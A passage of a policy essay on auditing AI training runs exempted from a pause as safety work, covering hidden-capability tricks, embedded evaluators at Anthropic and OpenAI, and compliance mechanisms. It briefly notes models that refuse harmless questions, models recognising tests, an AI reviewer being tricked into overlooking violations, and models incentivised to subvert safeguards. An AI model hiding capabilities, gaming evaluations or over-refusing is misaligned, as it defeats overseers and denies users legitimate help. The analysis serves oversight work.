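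A dishonest developer could try to make the measured gain smaller than the real one. Larsen and colleagues discuss this problem for pretraining loss, using the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues would have them read the training algorithms and datasets, and possibly train a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities. To use that last check on an exempt safety run, the authority would need permission to do some training of its own.

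Before-and-after tests also detect a large gain only once the more capable model exists. The authority could require the developer to keep the new parameters secure and the old version in service until the tests are complete, and to delete the new version if it fails. That would protect the public better than a fine, but the developer's staff would still have the knowledge they gained.

### The same run without the helpfulness data

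If the developer removes the 70,000 helpfulness comparisons, the case for an exemption looks much stronger. The purpose and method stay the same, but the run shrinks to about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP and all of its data now concerns harmlessness. The inspector has to measure the effect again, and might find that harmful answers fall to 2% and the coding score stays at 50%, but that the model now also refuses one in eight harmless questions about medicines.

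The table compares both versions with a dishonest run, in which a developer describes 100,000 comparisons of computer programs as safety data.

| Test | 30% harmlessness, 70% helpfulness | Harmlessness only | Disguised coding run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Training data | Depends on the required share and how the inspector counts it | Passes | Fails |
| Method | Passes | Passes | Passes |
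| Size | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Measured effect | Safer; coding gain unclear on 500 questions, probably real on 10,000 | Safer; no coding gain found | Fails if the gain is large enough to measure |

An inspector can tell the disguised run from the honest ones only by its data and its measured effect. The harmlessness-only run is the easiest to approve, but it produces the model users find more annoying, and a rule that required pure safety data would encourage developers to train models that refuse too much.

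An authority can reduce this problem by also allowing training on harmless requests that look alarming, such as a question about storing bleach safely. An inspector can distinguish these from a request to write a database program. The developer could then include enough of these examples to prevent needless refusals without adding all 70,000 of its helpfulness comparisons.

Before approving a much larger run, an inspector could ask the developer to train the model both with and without the helpfulness data. If harmful answers fall about as much without that data, the developer didn't need it to make the model safer. But the comparison requires a second training run, and an inspector with only 500 coding questions still couldn't tell whether the helpfulness data had caused the 2-point gain.

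### Checks from Scher's catalogue

Scher's catalogue describes 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with an agreement that restricts AI research. It leaves open which research to restrict, so an authority can't use it to decide where to draw the line between safety and capability. Scher groups the mechanisms by target: secret projects, declared organisations that do high-risk work, the use of known chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods. Four of the mechanisms are especially relevant to safety runs that are exempt from a pause.

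One is advance registration, where researchers submit their plans before they begin. For the invented run, the developer could file the mix of comparisons, the code, the planned compute and the results it expects, such as fewer than 5% harmful answers and a change in coding of no more than 1 point. It could not relabel the run afterwards to suit the results, and a larger coding gain would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also leave violators with fewer excuses, because they would have to deceive the reviewers or avoid registering. But he warns that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Medical regulators already require this kind of review for clinical trials, though Scher expects automated review of AI plans to be much faster.

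Another is automated review of code and data. An AI system could read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from the human inspectors. The inspectors would need to know that the review covered every run, and that nobody had tricked the AI system or trained it to overlook violations. Methods for checking the data are less developed. Scher points to proposed ways of proving that a developer trained a model on particular data, but they need more research before inspectors can use them.

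Resident auditors would work full time inside high-risk organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI company, an auditor could attend planning meetings, compare the registered plan with the actual run and ask why the developer changed the data halfway through. Auditors would help most with mixed runs like the invented one, where the paperwork can be accurate but incomplete, though they would still need a definition of a safety run.

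The fourth mechanism is to test models for unexplained gains in capability. Under a ban on both larger training runs and capability research, models shouldn't improve much, so a clear improvement suggests a violation. An exemption weakens this check because a developer can attribute the gain to permitted safety training. Scher also cautions that researchers can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He would treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

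Monitoring the chips would not help an inspector much. Software might distinguish training from inference by the chips' power and memory bandwidth use, but Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be much harder to enforce this way. Training on a harmlessness comparison puts almost the same load on a chip as training on a coding comparison of the same length.

### What outside evaluators can see now

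Outside evaluators had begun working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI by late 2026, but neither company has assigned them to classify training runs as safety or capability work.

In September, Amodei pledged ongoing, employee-like access for embedded evaluators, who would help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

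METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing. Inspectors enforcing an exemption could work similarly, giving full details to the authority and only a verdict to the public.

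METR has also shown that evaluators with private data can reach their own view of a company's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. This judgement concerned the models' capabilities, not which training run had produced them.

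OpenAI named four outside groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with records of its attempts and of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. As it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of its four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the safeguards around them.
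- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it makes clear that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is using interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

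Apollo's question about incentives is the closest to classifying a run, since its team has to examine the training data and work out what the run is teaching the model. OpenAI's description of the programme, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), mentions access to source code, training data and saved versions of models where an assessment needs them. An inspector would need the same materials to apply the data, method and effect tests to an exempt run.

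A developer can also reduce an inspector's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz also thought the pilot fell short of that promise, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, which could leave the group unable to reach a definite finding.

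*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The lack of authority matters most for a pause, because an evaluator who finds a coding project inside an exempt run can report it but can't make the company stop without legal power.

### Which exemptions an inspector could check

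An inspector could probably check a narrow refusal repair if the developer disclosed all the data. The developer in the pathogen case could submit its 10,000 example conversations, including harmless requests that look alarming, and use a standard fine-tuning method on the model it already sells. If the inspector read 300 conversations chosen at random and found nothing unrelated to refusal, they could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the full set was off topic.

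The inspector would also have to confirm that the developer had used only this file, and could do so by repeating a run this small. At the chip speed implied by the draft treaty's figures, sixteen H100 chips would need about six minutes for the 6 × 10^18 FLOP involved. With the same data, code and starting parameters, the inspector should get a very similar model. A limit on run size would keep such repetition practical. The inspector could also compare the model with the one from the start of the pause to see whether a series of repairs had gradually made it more capable.

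Some training to correct dishonesty could qualify in the same way if developers separated honesty from skill. To teach a coding assistant to report failed tests, a developer could give it finished programs with their test results and train it only to write the report. An inspector could verify that nothing in the data rewarded better programming. The assistant might learn less about reporting honestly on its own work than if it had written the programs itself, but the developer would have a much stronger claim to an exemption.

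Mixed preference training, as in the invented run, is a borderline case. An authority could approve it by setting a minimum share of safety data, a cap on code and a limit on how much the model may improve on a very large coding test. It would have to accept some wrong decisions, and developers would probably design their datasets to fall just within the limits.

Inspectors don't seem able to check open-ended alignment training with current tools. Researchers may need new methods, which an inspector can't compare with an approved list, and they may change the rewards when a model responds in unexpected ways. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the training material during the run, so nobody can review it all in advance. Because a better-behaved model often does better work, a gain in capability wouldn't show that the developer had cheated. An authority that wants this research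 to continue would have to approve projects one by one or rely on a budget and publication rules, which depend less on classifying each run correctly.
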